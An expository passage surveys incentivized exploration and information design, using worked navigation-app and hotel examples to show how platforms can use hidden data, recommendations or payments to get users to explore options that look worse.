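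Withholding information also reduces the payments the platform has to make. If drivers can see the state of the road for themselves, they need no payment on clear mornings, but on jammed ones the platform has to pay them the equivalent of 20 minutes, an average of 10 per morning. If drivers can't tell the mornings apart, their gains on clear mornings offset part of their losses in jams, and the average payment falls to 5.

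In the best-known result on payments, from *Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2014), users have the same information as the platform. They arrive one at a time, know the results of all earlier choices and pick whichever option looks best. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, gives the example of volunteer birdwatchers, who may go only where they expect many sightings and so leave other areas unrecorded.

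In this model, a platform could pay each user the whole difference between the option that looks best to her and the option that is best in the long run. This achieves the first best but may be expensive. Paying nothing is free but may lead to very little exploration. Frazier and his co-authors worked out what lies between. As Bimpikis and Papanastasiou set out the theorem, $\alpha$ is the share of the first-best total reward that the platform wants to guarantee, $\beta$ is its budget as a share of that same total, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, meaning how much the next user's reward counts relative to the present user's. The platform can guarantee $\alpha$ with budget $\beta$, whatever the options are like, if and only if

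$$\sqrt{\beta}+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;>\;\sqrt{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.99$ and no budget, the guarantee is below 1% of the first best. A budget of a quarter of the first-best reward guarantees three quarters of that reward for any $\delta$ below 1, since the two square roots then add up to 1. These are worst-case figures, and a platform facing an ordinary problem should do better. *Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015) reports that spending 20% is enough to guarantee 80%, but by the formula this is true only when $\delta$ is below 0.8. When $\delta = 0.99$, the platform needs to spend just over 30% to guarantee that 80%.

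Under the policy behind the theorem, the platform randomly offers each user either nothing or enough to make her choose the option it wants.

The payment needed to persuade a user varies from person to person. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends the model to users who value money differently, such as a professional photographer who won't accept a worse camera for a discount that would win over an amateur. The more the platform can find out about how a user values money, the better the guarantee it can achieve. The paper also assumes that the platform sees which option the user took. If the platform sees only how well the choice turned out, no payment scheme can induce users to make the best choices.

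Differences in taste, however, can save the platform money, because some users will choose the less popular options anyway and the platform learns from these users without paying them. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, find that if users fall into a limited number of taste groups, the total expected payment stays below a fixed amount however many users arrive.

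Payments can also bias the feedback a platform collects, since a customer who got a discount may write a kinder review. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) allows for this bias and still finds schemes whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of users, so the average payment shrinks towards zero. However, *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) notes that regulation or ethics may rule out payments in some settings.

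A payment can also depend on how the advice turns out. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies such guarantees, like a shopkeeper's promise to refund a defective product. The app could promise to pay the driver the equivalent of 10 minutes each time it sends her into a jam. She would then be willing to follow the first-best recommendations, at the same average cost to the platform as paying 5 for every trip, and the platform would have its own reason to avoid jams. But Geffner also finds that when the adviser and the user both commit to payments at the same time, their combined payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments.

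## What happens when the platform shares its data?

In the two-road example, the platform automatically learned the state of the road every morning, and a trip's benefit to later drivers was fixed at 25 minutes. A real navigation app learns about a road only when someone drives it, and a report helps only if later drivers use it. Li and colleagues model such a platform and compare what happens when it ignores its users' reports, publishes them, or keeps them private.

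### A road that changes

Drivers set out one after another, and each chooses between two roads. The safe road always costs the same. The risky road switches back and forth between a good and a bad condition, and neither the drivers nor the platform can see it switch. A driver on the risky road may meet a hazard such as black ice, more often when the condition is bad, and the platform learns whether she did. The road changes by itself, whether or not anyone drives on it, and drivers don't slow each other down. (When they do, hiding the data can fail completely, as Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, show.)

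Let $x$ be the platform's running probability that the road is bad. Suppose a driver meets a hazard with probability $p_H$ on a bad road and $p_L$ on a good one. After a report of a hazard, Bayes' rule gives

$$x'=\frac{x\,p_H}{x\,p_H+(1-x)\,p_L}$$

After a trip without a hazard, $1-p_H$ and $1-p_L$ take the places of $p_H$ and $p_L$. If nobody took the road, $x'$ equals $x$. The platform then allows for the chance that the road changes before the next trip. If a bad road stays bad with probability $q_{HH}$ and a good one stays good with probability $q_{LL}$, the next driver faces

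$$x_{\text{next}}=x'\,q_{HH}+(1-x')(1-q_{LL})$$

For example, let $x$ be 0.5, $p_H$ 0.8, $p_L$ 0.2, and both $q$'s 0.9. A hazard raises $x$ to 0.8, which becomes 0.74 by the next trip. A trip without a hazard lowers it to 0.2, which becomes 0.26. If no more reports come in, $x$ drifts back to 0.5, the share of time the road is bad in the long run, so a report becomes less informative as it ages.

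The rest of the section uses a simpler case. A trip on the risky road costs 1 with a hazard and 0 without one, and the safe road costs 0.5. A driver on the risky road meets a hazard exactly when the road is bad, so each trip reveals the condition. The condition stays the same from one trip to the next with probability 0.9. Here $x$ is also the expected cost of the risky road.

### What the next driver wants and what a planner wants

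A myopic driver who knows $x$ takes the risky road if $x$ is at most 0.5, so she takes it after a trip without a hazard, when $x$ is 0.1, but not after a hazard, when $x$ is 0.9.

A planner also counts the cost to later drivers. Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, and let $V(x)$ be the lowest total cost the planner can expect from now on. Then

$$V(x)=\min\Bigl\{\,0.5+\beta\,V(0.1+0.8x),\;\; x+\beta\bigl[x\,V(0.9)+(1-x)\,V(0.1)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

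The first option is the safe road, which costs 0.5 and leaves the planner's estimate slightly more out of date. The second is the risky road, which costs $x$ on average. Afterwards the planner knows the road's condition, so the next driver faces a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1.

The planner would choose the risky road whenever the myopic driver would, because the road looks better now and the driver's report can't do any harm, since the planner is free to ignore it. But the planner will sometimes also send a driver down the risky road when it looks worse than the safe one, to find out whether it has recovered. Li and Duan likewise describe the 2018 model as showing that a selfish user always explores the risky road too little.

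### A platform without data

A platform that ignores all reports recommends the road with the lower long-run average cost. Drivers follow this advice, but it doesn't help them because they could have worked it out themselves.

Li and colleagues measure the damage with the *price of anarchy*, the worst-case ratio of the social cost under selfish choice to the lowest possible social cost. Without data, it is infinite. For example, suppose the safe road costs 0.4 and the risky road changes condition only once in 10,000 trips on average. In the long run the risky road is bad half the time, so its average cost is 0.5 and everyone takes the safe road. Suppose also that the last person to drive the risky road found it good. A planner who used that report would send drivers there until one of them met a hazard. With $\beta = 0.99$, the planner's total cost would be at most about 0.4, while drivers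 without data incur 0.4 on every trip, a total of 40. The ratio is about 100. If the road changes once in a million trips, the ratio is nearly 10,000, and it grows without limit as changes become rarer.

### A platform that shares its data

If the app shows every driver the current value of $x$, then as long as drivers find the road good, $x$ stays at 0.1 and the next driver takes it too. After ten such trips on average, someone meets a hazard. The next driver sees 0.9 and takes the safe road. The drivers after her see 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and 0.664, with the gap to 0.5 shrinking by a fifth each time. The number never falls to 0.5, so nobody ever goes back, even though after 20 trips the road is almost as likely to be good as bad. Every trip after the hazard therefore costs 0.5, as it would without an app.

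The platform could still recommend the risky road to get a report. But a driver who sees $x = 0.664$ expects to lose by going, so she ignores the recommendation. Li and colleagues conclude that when a platform shares its data, users follow its advice only if that advice is also the best myopic choice.

In this example, drivers never return to the risky road after a hazard because the safe road costs no more than the risky road's long-run average. If the safe road cost 0.51, drivers would return on the eighteenth trip after each hazard, and the average cost would be about 0.42. A planner could reduce it to 0.364. Sharing the data would then recover part of the possible gain, but drivers would still wait much too long before trying the risky road again.

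With shared data, the price of anarchy is $1/(1-\beta)$. To show that it is no higher, we compare the planner with selfish drivers who start from the same point. As long as the selfish drivers take the risky road, the planner does too, so the costs are identical. Once a selfish driver takes the safe road, at cost $c_M$, no later selfish driver has an expected cost above $c_M$, since the safe road is always available. The selfish drivers' total cost from that trip on is therefore at most $c_M/(1-\beta)$. The planner's total from that trip on is at least $c_M$, because neither road costs less than $c_M$ on that trip.

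The ratio can get as close to this limit as we like. Let the safe road cost 0.001, let $x$ be just above 0.001, and suppose the risky road practically never changes. Every selfish driver takes the safe road, and with $\beta = 0.99$ their total cost is 0.1. A planner would send the first driver down the risky road at a cost of about 0.001 and would almost certainly find it good for everyone who follows. The planner's total cost is about 0.0011, so the ratio is about 91. As the safe road's cost and $x$ shrink together, the ratio approaches 100.

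A price of anarchy of 100 is much better than an infinite one, but the price of anarchy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1, and a $\beta$ close to 1 is the natural assumption for a platform that cares about future users as much as present ones. The price of anarchy is a worst case. In the worked case, selfish drivers with shared data have a long-run cost of 0.5 per trip, about 1.4 times the planner's best of 0.359.

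### A platform that hides its data

Suppose the app now hides $x$ from drivers and only recommends a road. It recommends the risky road as long as drivers find it good. After a hazard, it recommends the safe road for a few trips and then sends a driver back to check the risky road. If she meets a hazard, the app repeats the process.

A driver who hears "risky road" can't tell whether the previous driver found it good or whether she is the one sent to check. Suppose the app waits for four safe trips. Let $h$ be the share of drivers sent to the risky road who meet a hazard. Those who follow a good trip meet one with probability 0.1, and those who are sent to check after a hazard meet one with probability 0.664. Each hazard leads to exactly one check, so a share $h$ of the drivers sent there are checking. Therefore

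$$h = 0.1\,(1-h)+0.664\,h,\qquad h=\frac{0.1}{1.1-0.664}\approx 0.229$$

The risky road costs her 0.229 on average, less than half the cost of the safe road, so she takes it.

She also follows the advice to take the safe road. The app gives this advice one to four trips after a hazard report. Averaged over these possibilities, the chance that the other road is bad is 0.795.

For every 100 trips that the app sends to the risky road, about 23 end in a hazard, at a cost of 23. These hazards lead to about 92 trips on the safe road, which cost 46. The total cost is 69 for 192 trips, or about 0.359 per trip.

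| Safe trips before checking | Chance of a hazard after "risky road" | Average cost per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.229 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.361 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.385 |
| Never checks | – | 0.5 |

If all trips count equally, waiting for four is the best the app can do. The average cost per trip would be 0.25 if the platform could see the road without sending anyone, so the other 0.109 comes from having to learn by sending drivers. The average driver's cost is 28% lower than it would be if drivers could see all the data. She gets all the benefit here, whereas she gained nothing from the platform in the earlier example of pooling up to the limit.

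The app has to hide more than $x$. If it showed the time of the last report from the risky road, a driver sent to check would see that nobody had been there for a while, conclude that the chance of a hazard was 0.664, and refuse to go. Everyone's cost would then return to 0.5.

### Why drivers obey

Li and colleagues prove that users will follow the optimal policy if the platform hides its data (Theorem 9). The proof relies on what a user believes when she can't see the platform's number.

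If all other drivers comply, the platform's $x$ changes by fixed random rules, and in the long run it takes each value on a fixed share of trips. These shares form the *stationary distribution*. In the worked case, $x$ is 0.1 on 40.2% of trips and takes each of the values 0.9, 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and 0.664 on about 12%. A driver who doesn't know where she is in this process should assign each value a probability equal to its share. With these weights, the values average to 0.5, which is her prior.

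A user who is told to take the safe road does best to obey, whatever the hidden value of $x$ is. The optimal policy recommends that road only when the risky road is worse for her right now, because whenever the risky road is better for her, the planner also wants her on it.

The risky road takes more work, because for some hidden values of $x$ she would be better off refusing. Let $r$ be the share of trips on which the platform recommends the risky road, $C$ their average cost, and $c_M$ the cost of the safe road. The average cost of a trip under the policy is $rC+(1-r)c_M$. The platform could have sent everyone down the safe road for $c_M$ each. If the optimal policy is at least as good as that, then

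$$rC+(1-r)\,c_M\;\le\;c_M,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad C\le c_M$$

This is the obedience constraint for the risky road. If drivers lost on average by following that advice, the platform would be better off never giving it.

The argument above compares long-run averages, but the optimal policy minimises the discounted total cost starting from today's $x$. The argument still holds for any discount factor. From any starting value, the policy's discounted total is at most $c_M/(1-\beta)$, the total for always taking the safe road. If the starting value is drawn from the stationary distribution, it has the same distribution on every later trip, so each trip has the same expected cost $A$ and the discounted total is $A/(1-\beta)$. Hence $A \le c_M$.

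In the earlier two-road example, the first best failed because the 25 minutes went to other people and did not count in the driver's own payoff. In this model, a driver sent to the risky road is usually there because someone else's trip showed that it was good. In the worked case, this is true of 77 out of 100 such drivers. The other 23 are sent to check the road, and no driver knows which group she is in. As far as she can tell, her trip is an average one, and the planner minimises the cost of an average trip.

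The proof relies on very little that is specific to roads. Madsen and Shmaya (2024), in *Collective Upkeep*, study a similar problem in which the quality of a risky option renews at random times. Users arrive in a steady state, so they can't learn anything from the date about what the platform knows. Madsen and Shmaya find that identical users follow the first-best recommendations, and they credit Kremer and colleagues with the corresponding observation for a fixed number of users who don't know their order of arrival.

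When users differ, some may not follow the recommendations. In the worked case, a driver who minds hazards more than about 2.2 times as much as the others would refuse the risky road, since 0.229 × 2.2 is more than 0.5. In Madsen and Shmaya's model, the planner wants the option tested by whoever loses least by testing it, including people who gain little from good advice. Those people do better by opting out, so the platform has to ask them to do less testing.

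### When the policy is not quite optimal

Li and colleagues also examined obedience with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run cost of each choice by trial and error. They limited its memory to length $K$. Obedience failed for some parameter ranges, but these ranges became trivial once $K$ was 6 or more.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 9, which is about the exact optimum, because a program with a short memory may not find that optimum. In the worked case, the platform has to remember a hazard from five trips back to time its check. Bad timing can lose the drivers' trust. If the safe road cost 0.3 and the platform checked after only one safe trip, the chance of a hazard after a "risky road" recommendation would be 0.357, and drivers would refuse to follow it. They would follow it if the platform waited for two or more safe trips.

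It is also stable for everyone to ignore the app, as it was for the two investing firms. A driver who thinks nobody follows the app's advice also thinks the app has had no reports from the risky road for a long time, so she learns almost nothing from it.

### What drivers must not know

The stationary distribution is the right belief for someone who arrives at a random moment and has seen nothing of the past. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, note that this can be proved in some cases, such as when users arrive at random times at a constant average rate. The share of users who find the system in a given condition then equals the share of time it spends in that condition. This reasoning does not cover a driver who opens the app because it has just started snowing, since the time of arrival then depends on current conditions.

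Iyer and colleagues also study users who see the history with a delay. They prove that the platform's best payoff never falls as the delay grows, from users seeing the full history to seeing none of it. In one example, the platform's payoff is 1 when users know nothing of the past, because they always take its preferred action, and 0.52 when they know all of it. They also construct a simple policy that ignores the history, gets close to the best payoff, and still persuades users if the delay is long enough.

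In the worked case, the app can publish its log of trips without harm if the newest entry is at least 11 trips old. The chance of a hazard on the risky road then never exceeds 0.44, whatever the log shows, and drivers obey. With a shorter delay, they may refuse. If the log shows a hazard exactly five trips ago, a driver sent to the risky road knows that she is there to check, and she refuses. If the newest entry is a hazard ten trips ago, the driver who checked five trips ago may have met another hazard, or she and every driver since may have found the road good. Weighing these possibilities gives a 0.523 chance of a hazard, so the current driver again refuses.

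A driver who remembers meeting a hazard, and knows that exactly five or ten trips have gone by since then, can also make the same calculation without any log. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) argues that repeat drivers, who plan ahead and have each seen different things, need new mechanisms. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) models drivers who return every day and can learn from the traffic. If many cars switch to the risky road, a driver on the safe one can infer that the risky road was good the day before. Unlike myopic drivers, these drivers also have a reason to explore, since they can use what they find on later trips. Meigs and colleagues find that the best policy tells some, but not all, of the other drivers about a good road.

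Sometimes the platform can't hide the past. In Vasal, Subramanian and Anastasopoulos (2018), *Incentive design for learning in user-recommendation systems with time-varying states*, online buyers can all see what earlier buyers did, and the quality of the product changes over time. Each buyer also has a private and unreliable impression of its quality, which she can report at a small cost. Selfish buyers don't report theirs. The planner offers to cover this cost only when the public evidence is in the range where selfish buyers and the planner would act differently. In simulations, this closes most of the gap between the selfish outcome and the planner's. The payments are small because buyers soon learn the product's quality and it rarely changes. If only some users have seen the records and the platform knows which ones, it can explore with the rest and may not need payments, as *On Incentivized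 Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) shows in an example.

### The first driver

Theorem 9 describes a platform that has been running for a long time. At launch the platform has no private data, so the first driver has as much information about the road as it does.

Suppose the safe road costs 0.49. Once the app is running, drivers have good reason to obey it, since 0.229 is far below 0.49. But the first driver knows that her chance of a hazard is 0.5, so she takes the safe road and the app learns nothing. The second driver knows this and does the same, as does everyone after her. The policy therefore never gets started, even though drivers would willingly follow it in the long run.

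In this case, if the platform pays the first driver 0.01 to take the risky road, later drivers will follow its advice without payment, even if each knows her exact place in line. The sixth driver is the hardest to convince. If the app sends her to the risky road, either the first five drivers all found it good, or the first driver met a hazard and the sixth is being sent to check the road again. Her chance of a hazard is 0.44. The chance rises and falls for later drivers, but by the hundredth driver it is within 0.001 of 0.229. By then, a driver's place in line tells her almost nothing, because the road has changed so often that its initial condition barely matters.

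Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, show that a little uncertainty about their place in the sequence is enough for users to follow recommendations, even in a much more general setting where conditions may change and users may disagree about the odds. They use *swap regret*, which measures how much better the results would have been if every recommendation of one option had been a recommendation of another. If swap regret is low, then over the times an option was recommended, it did about as well on average as any alternative would have. A user who could be anywhere in the sequence faces this average, so she has almost nothing to gain by disobeying. Roughly speaking, it is enough for her to be unsure of her place by about 500 in either direction. She can also know what time it is, as long as she doesn't know how many people have used the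 service before her.

In the model of Kremer and colleagues, where the options never change and users know their exact places in line, the platform has to satisfy a separate obedience constraint for each user.

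## How can advice lead users to try what looks worse?

Kremer and colleagues solve this problem exactly for two options and a line of users who each choose once. Suppose the options are two hotels, the Swan and the Crown. Each gives every guest the same fixed reward, so one stay reveals it, but nobody knows either reward at the start. With the numbers from their example, the Swan's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and the Crown's anywhere from −5 to 5. Guests know these ranges and their own place in line, but not what earlier guests chose or got. The platform sees every result.

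The Swan averages 2 and the Crown 0, so guest 1 chooses the Swan. But the Crown is better 30% of the time, and someone has to stay there to find out whether it is. *Exploration* means taking an action that looks worse now because its result informs later choices.

Under full disclosure, guest 2 tries the Crown only if the Swan's reward was negative, which happens one time in six. Otherwise she chooses the Swan, and so does everyone after her. Later guests get 2.25 on average, compared with 2 if they had no information and 2.6 if they knew both rewards.

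Slivkins proves a general version of this failure. When users see the full history and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that nobody ever tries the option with the lower prior average reward is at least the difference between the two options' prior averages. Dividing the hotel rewards by 10 to fit that range gives a lower bound of 0.2, and the actual chance is five in six.

### One guest at a time

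Suppose the platform instead hides the Swan's reward and recommends the Crown to guest 2 whenever that reward was 1 or less. When she hears "Crown", she knows that the Swan's reward is between −1 and 1, so it averages 0, the same as the Crown's. She is indifferent and follows the recommendation. This doubles the chance that she tries the Crown, from one in six to one in three.

The platform may recommend the Crown to guest 3 for two reasons. Either guest 2 stayed there and found it better than the Swan, or the Swan's reward was a little above 1, nobody has tried the Crown, and the platform is using guest 3 to test it. She can't tell which, so the platform can include some tests as long as her expected gain when the Crown has proved better is at least as large as her expected loss from the tests.

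Let $i$ be the highest Swan reward at which the platform has already had the Crown tested, and let $j$ be the new limit for the next guest. If the Swan's reward is $r$, the Crown beats it with probability $(5-r)/10$, and by $(5-r)/2$ on average. Testing the Crown costs the guest $r$ on average, since she gives up $r$ for an option that averages 0. She is indifferent when

$$\int_{-1}^{i}\frac{(5-r)^2}{20}\,dr=\int_{i}^{j} r\,dr,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad j^2=i^2+\frac{216-(5-i)^3}{30}$$

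Starting from $i=1$, the limit for guest 3 is 2.46. If the whole story is repeated 100 times, she hears "Crown" in about 41 of them. In 17 of those, the Crown has proved better and she gains 2.53 on average. In the other 24, she is testing it and loses 1.73 on average, so the gains and losses cancel out.

| Guest | Tests the Crown if the Swan's reward is | Chance that she is the one to test it | Her average reward |
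| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 33.3% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18.4% | 2 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 14.8% | 2 |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9.1% | 2.17 |
| 7 and later | – | 0% | 2.6 |

Kremer and colleagues give 3.23 as the limit for guest 3 and have guest 4 cover everything above it. Their worked calculation does not account for the Crown beating the Swan in only half of guest 2's tests. The figures in the table come from their general condition instead.

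On average, guests 2 to 5 do as well with the platform as without it. A planner who could give orders would always send guest 2 to the Crown. Guest 2 would then average 0, and everyone after her would average 2.6. The total over all guests would be only 0.23 higher than under the policy in the table, however many guests there are.

### Why the limits rise

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy always uses an increasing series of thresholds, one for each guest. A guest tests the Crown if the Swan's reward falls between the previous guest's threshold and her own. Once the platform knows both rewards, it recommends the better one. The platform can ask each guest to bear only a limited expected loss, and it gets the most tests for that loss when the Swan is poor, because the guest then gives up little by leaving it. Later guests also gain most from knowing about the Crown when the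 Swan is poor.

The number of guests who explore is bounded, however long the line is. In the example, the expected losses left to spread over guests after guest 2 total 2, the difference between the two averages. Each later guest can bear at least 0.42 of this, because the gain from proven cases only grows as the platform learns more. So at most five more guests are needed, and in fact it takes four. Since the total loss is bounded, the average loss per guest compared with the first best shrinks in proportion to one over the number of guests.

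Some tests aren't worth making when few guests will follow. With only 100 guests, the platform stops testing when the Swan's reward is above about 4.07, because guest 5 would lose more than the 95 guests after her would gain in total.

A planner who also has money should spend all of it on guest 2, according to Kremer and colleagues. In the example, paying her 2 would get her to test the Crown every time.

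### When no advice works

Suppose instead that the Swan's reward lies between 1 and 5. Guest 2 then knows that the Swan is better than the Crown's average of 0, whatever guest 1 found. She ignores any recommendation of the Crown, and so does everyone after her, since the platform never learns anything about the Crown.

Slivkins extends this to noisy rewards. An obedient policy can get someone to try the less promising option if and only if some number of trials of the favourite could make the other option look better. This condition can fail even when the favourite might turn out to be terrible. For example, if the Crown's quality is always the Swan's minus some amount unrelated to the Swan's quality, then a bad stay at the Swan lowers expectations of both equally, and no number of stays at the Swan will persuade anyone to switch.

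### Guests who don't know their place

So far each guest has known her exact place in line. Suppose instead that guests 2 to 6 know only that they are somewhere in that group. The platform can now send guest 2 to the Crown every time. She loses 2 on average, but the other four gain 0.6 each from her discovery, or 2.4 in total. Since each guest could be any of the five, she gains on average by following the recommendation, and the platform achieves the first best. With a group of four, the other three would gain only 1.8, less than guest 2 loses, and the platform would have to explore less.

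Kremer and colleagues find that only the first guest in each such group should explore, and that merging neighbouring groups always improves the outcome. But guests would then have a reason to spend effort finding out their place in the order. A planner who worries about this may prefer the policy for guests who already know their place.

### Hiding rare exploration among good advice

Real hotels have good and bad days, so one stay doesn't reliably show how good a hotel is. Kremer and colleagues therefore give the same advice to a large batch of users and treat the batch's average reward as the result. HiddenPersuasion, a method in Slivkins' chapter, is simpler and more general. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the platform recommends whatever it wants someone to try. Otherwise it recommends the option that looks best given its data. The user sees only the recommendation, not which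 rule produced it.

Let $G$ be the advantage that the platform, given its data, expects the less promising option to have over the favourite. $G$ is usually negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, users will obey if

$$\varepsilon<\tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(G,0)\bigr]$$

Let $A = \mathbb{E}[\max(G,0)]$ be the average gain from switching to the other option exactly when the data favour it, and let $D$ be the difference between the two prior averages. The platform gives its best advice with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which contributes $(1-\varepsilon)A$ to the average gain of a user who is recommended the less promising option. The rest of the time, in the worst case, it recommends that option exactly when the data are against it. Since $G$ averages $-D$, this lowers her average gain by at most $\varepsilon(A+D)$. She gains overall if $\varepsilon$ is below $A/(2A+D)$. Because neither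 $A$ nor $D$ can exceed 1, $\varepsilon = A/3$ is always low enough.

In the two-hotel example, the Swan's reward is negative one time in six and then averages −0.5, so $A$ is 1/12. If the platform always recommends the Crown when it explores, guest 2 will follow the recommendation as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/25. The general condition, applied after dividing the rewards by 10, limits $\varepsilon$ to 1/360. It is stricter because it has to hold for any prior and any option the platform might want to try.

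The platform can repeat the procedure for every user. It first collects some trials of the favourite, which everyone is willing to provide. After that, with probability $\varepsilon$, it lets a learning algorithm choose the recommendation, and otherwise it recommends what looks best given the results of those exploratory trials. It has to check the condition only at the start, because more information can't make the option to switch less valuable, so $A$ never falls as data accumulate.

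Any learning algorithm can be used, including one designed for users who always follow recommendations, but it runs more slowly. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/25, it chooses for one user in 25.

### What obedience costs in the long run

Computer scientists measure such policies by their *regret*, the total reward users would have got if everyone had taken the best option, minus what they actually got. Under full disclosure, regret grows in proportion to the number of users $T$, because there is a fixed chance that everyone settles on the worse option permanently. With Kremer and colleagues' batches, it grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

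Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, reduce this to the best rate that any algorithm can achieve, even with users who always obey. For $m$ options, where the best is better than the next by $\Delta$, the regret of their policy is at most

$$c_P+c_0\,\min\Bigl(\frac{m}{\Delta}\log T,\;\sqrt{m\,T\log T}\Bigr)$$

where $c_0$ is a fixed number and $c_P$ depends only on the prior. For a million users, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, leaving constants and logarithms aside. The improvement comes from letting early results guide later exploration, so that the platform stops trying bad options early.

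The extra loss from needing users to follow advice willingly enters through $c_P$, which measures how hard it is to convince someone to try an option that looks bad. It can be arbitrarily large, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options. Lyu (2024), in *Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform*, objects to judging policies by growth rates at all, because the rate stays the same if every loss is multiplied by ten and does not show how early users fare.

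Mansour and colleagues also defend this exploration as fair, because users don't lose on average by taking part. They argue that payments, by contrast, don't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial and may attract poorer patients more than others, so that the results no longer represent the general population. A planner who wants to identify the worst options, perhaps to ban them, can also use their method to get users to test those options thoroughly.

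Their method requires the platform to have only limited knowledge of users' prior beliefs, while the method of Ramalingam and colleagues requires none.

### Thompson sampling and the first samples

*Thompson sampling* is a standard learning algorithm that explores without a separate exploration step. Before each recommendation, the platform draws a random guess of each option's quality from its current posterior, then recommends the option with the highest guess. An option with a 10% chance of being the best therefore gets 10% of the recommendations.

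At launch this doesn't work as advice, because the platform has no data. Its draw is pure chance, so a guest who hears "Crown" still expects 2 from the Swan and 0 from the Crown. Once the platform has plenty of data on both hotels, its draws nearly always pick the better one, and hearing "Crown" is a good reason to go there. Sellke's *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* describes a 2022 result by Sellke and Slivkins that if the qualities of the options are independent, users will follow Thompson sampling after the platform has collected enough initial samples. The need to make users willing to follow the advice therefore adds a loss only while the platform is collecting those samples.

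The remaining problem is the number of samples needed. Sellke extends the result to options that share features. Each option is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its average reward depends on how well it lines up with an unknown direction, so trying one option gives information about the others. But for some sets of options, the number of users needed to collect the first samples grows exponentially with $d$.

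*Geometry Meets Incentives* finds that this barrier disappears when the options fill a ball. The number of samples then grows only polynomially with $d$, provided that the prior isn't too lopsided or too concentrated in any direction. On a ball, any new information shifts the best option slightly, so the platform can use a little information to get users to try something slightly different. If the set of options has corners instead, the best option is a corner, and a little new information usually doesn't change it.

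The algorithm starts with a recommendation that tilts very slightly towards an unexplored direction. The results justify a new recommendation with at least twice the tilt, and so on. If the first tilt is one part in a billion, about 30 doublings are enough. The paper suggests that the method should also work for other smooth shapes, but proves it only for the ball. If the platform then switches to Thompson sampling, the guarantee of obedience is only approximate.

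### New products

It is harder to get users to try a new film than a second hotel, because the platform may have no recommendations of good films among which to hide exploratory ones. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) studies a platform that learns about a new product gradually. Suppose a good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth 0, and watching costs 0.5. Out of 100 new films, 40 are good, so nobody watches without advice. The platform's research identifies 5 of the good ones before release and reveals nothing about the other 95, of which 35 are good.

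The platform recommends the 5 films to everybody and each of the 95 to a randomly chosen fifth of its users. A user gets recommendations for 24 films, 5 that the platform knows to be good and 19 that it doesn't know to be good. On average 7 of the 19 are good, so 12 of her 24 recommendations are good, which is just enough to make her watch. Che and Hörner call the unwarranted recommendations "spam". The platform learns from the early viewers' reports which of the 95 films are worth recommending to later users, so the spam is worthwhile if the next wave of users counts at least 0.72 times as much as the first.

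If users can wait for the reports and lose only a tenth of the film's value by waiting, the platform can recommend an unproven film to fewer than one user in a hundred, because anyone who suspects that she is a tester would do better to come back later.

In the full model, the platform learns continuously, partly from viewers and partly from other sources such as fans who would watch anything. It can't recommend the film on the day of release, because users know that no good news can have arrived yet. As time passes without good news, the platform's own estimate of the film falls. But users don't know that none has arrived, and they think it increasingly likely that some has, so they find a recommendation more credible. With the same prior and cost as before, the platform can recommend the film to one user in five when its estimate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.37, and to one in three when its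 estimate has fallen to 1/3.

Under the best policy, the platform recommends as much as users will accept until the estimate reaches a cutoff, and then stops. A planner who could give orders would use the same cutoff but reach it sooner. If the platform spends more on its own research, it learns more directly and its recommendations become more believable.

Che and Hörner also look at other settings. If everyone sees the same rating, the platform can't spread the tests over a fraction of its users, so it waits for a random moment to give an unproven film a good rating, and learning is slower on average. If users can choose when to look, the platform should say nothing for a while after the release and then recommend the film to many people at once. And if users differ in how much they mind watching a bad film and the platform can't see this, full transparency may be the best it can do.

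### Standards that fall and then rise

In Che and Hörner's basic model, good news proves that a product's quality is high. Lyu allows for good and bad reviews that are only suggestive, and for a product that is sold for a limited time. The platform recommends the product whenever it puts the probability of high quality above a threshold, and the best threshold generally falls and then rises over the product's life.

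The platform's standard for recommending a product starts high because consumers know that the platform has little information yet, so only selective recommendations persuade them. As reviews come in, consumers become easier to convince, and the platform can lower its standard to learn more. The standard rises again near the end of the product's life because few buyers are left to benefit from another review.

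A young product may therefore disappear from the recommendations and come back without any new reviews. After a bad review, the platform's estimate of the product may fall below the threshold, and the platform stops recommending it. If the threshold is still falling, it drops below the estimate a few periods later, and the platform starts recommending the product again.

Lyu also considers a platform that earns a commission on each sale. Early on, a higher commission generally leaves the standard unchanged, because consumers' scepticism already keeps the platform from lowering it. Later, when scepticism no longer constrains the platform, the standard falls further than it would with a lower commission. The standard is also lower when customers arrive more often, because each review then helps more people and consumers expect the platform to know more.

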